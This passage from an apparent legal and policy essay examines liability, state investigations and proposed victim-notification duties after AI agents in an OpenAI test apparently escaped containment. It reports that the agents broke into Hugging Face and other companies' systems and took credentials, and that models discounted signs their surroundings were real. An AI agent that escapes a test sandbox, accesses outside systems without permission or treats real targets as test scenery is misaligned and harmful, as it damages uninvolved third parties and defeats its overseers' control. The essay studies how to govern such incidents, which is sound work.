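### Who pays, and whether anyone committed a crime

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately broken into Hugging Face in the same way, it would probably be a crime under the Act and lead to an indictment or sanctions. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in, and prosecutors cannot charge an agent. OpenAI's staff look careless because they knew from the June alert that agents were going beyond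 the test, but carelessness does not meet the Act's requirement of intent.

Lowenstein thinks the Act and similar state laws may still be relevant to parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It treats an agent's apparent understanding that a target is real as evidence about foreseeability and supervision, but not as proof of anyone's intent. Anthropic found in September that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, which would matter to such an argument.

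Negligence is a more natural claim. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused it a loss as a result. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen further escapes, though perhaps not that Hugging Face would be the victim. The losses were mainly staff time and the cost of rebuilding systems, so the claim would again face the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial harm.

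Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, compares the intrusion to an industrial accident. He argues that customers hit by a cloud outage had at least chosen the supplier, whereas Hugging Face, like a town downwind of a chemical plant, had accepted no part of the risk from OpenAI's test. He writes that there was no contract. None covered the test, but OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and had presumably accepted terms against breaking into the platform, so Hugging Face may have had a contract claim that most victims would not have.

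The comparison could also support strict liability, under which US courts make people who carry out unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, pay for the damage even if they took care. The court would not have to decide what an AI agent intended. But it would have to accept that running a test on sealed-off machines is comparable to setting off explosives, and the company being sued would insist that the test was meant to be safe.

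European law offers a victim like Hugging Face little more. A new product liability directive covers software and AI, but only individuals can claim under it. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Delangue's statement that OpenAI had no malicious intent doesn't rule out a civil claim. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) includes a Hugging Face lawsuit in its list of OpenAI incidents.

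### Investigations, hearings and proposed amendments

Duball reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The subpoena covers the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Duball also cited reports that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Investigators can use a subpoena to find out when OpenAI told Modal and the unnamed Organization 1 that its agents had been in their systems. No reporting law required OpenAI to record those dates.

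At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." In response to criticism of the threshold, the Office of Emergency Services said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, either of which might have helped in July. It is less certain that the intrusion would have had to be reported, because the bill's definition of an incident also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of mass harm.

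On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This trigger fits July's events far better than the existing one because it requires neither deception nor a billion dollars in damage. As reported, the proposal would protect third parties through monitoring and stronger security, but would not require developers to notify them.

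Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much the government would learn from a report. They suggest including surprising behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and security failures, and letting a regulator adjust the list. A developer busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later. They also want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, which is the closest their article comes to a duty towards responders. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also calls for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents.

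Federal lawmakers have held hearings but passed no comprehensive AI law. In testimony to two House Oversight subcommittees, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to argue for congressional leadership (Leiserson, 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, the agency that victims of cyberattacks are supposed to call, had no visible part in it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

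### What a duty to responders could require

The federal practices of October 2026 ask developers to coordinate with affected parties but are voluntary. A short binding rule could require anyone operating an AI agent to notify an outsider within 24 hours if the operator has good reason to believe that the agent entered or changed the outsider's system, or took something from it, without permission. The notice would list the systems, times and credentials involved and name someone with authority to stop the agent. If the operator couldn't identify the outsider, it would notify the hosting provider or the national response team.

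Under this rule, OpenAI would have had until 21 July to tell Hugging Face, which is roughly when it did. The rule would have made more difference to Modal and Organization 1, and to the victims of any operator less willing to admit what happened. For Hugging Face to have learned sooner, the law would also have needed to require operators to keep a contact line open at all times, like the shipper's emergency number or the robotaxi companies' 30-second line, so that a victim could contact the operator first.

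Cost is a fair objection to that second duty. Staffing a line for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time people, more than many startups employ. Chemical shippers solved the same problem by paying for a shared call centre. Lawmakers could also require the round-the-clock line only from large developers and hosts, and let small companies meet the duty by emailing a notice. SB 53 similarly limits its heaviest duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

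A workable trigger is harder to write. Developers have logged tens of thousands of agent incidents, and if they sent a notice for each one, victims of real intrusions would miss theirs. The Carnegie report warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. But a duty limited to actual unauthorised access would exclude failed attempts and breaches of the developer's own rules, and a company could still be unsure whether its agent had permission. Lawmakers could let the company send a provisional notice and correct it later, as SB 53 already allows for reports to the state.

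The developer of an open-weight model cannot see who runs it, so a duty on developers alone would miss the agents that worry responders most. It might also encourage careless operators to switch to open-weight models. A duty on operators would cover the many companies that run these models openly, but anonymous operators will ignore it. In those cases, the hosting provider is the only company the law can realistically bind. The law could require it to answer a credible report within an hour and preserve its records.

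Security staff also worry that an early notice would reveal an unpatched flaw to people who might exploit or leak it. Hugging Face could have acted on a list of stolen credentials and affected machines without knowing how the agents had escaped OpenAI's network. The maker of the flawed software needs those details, and OpenAI gave them to JFrog separately. Anyone who wants to sue could still use a notice as evidence. The Commission tells providers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a law on notices to victims could give them similar protection without blocking claims over the intrusion itself.

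A duty to notify that starts when an operator learns of an intrusion rewards operators who don't look. I find this the most serious objection to such a duty, though companies rarely raise it in public. Anthropic found its incidents only because it chose to search its old test runs, and it might have hesitated to search if notice had been compulsory and expensive. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments, which companies may skip if only an assessment can trigger a report. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require operators of highly capable agents to keep records and search them regularly, whether or not anyone has complained.
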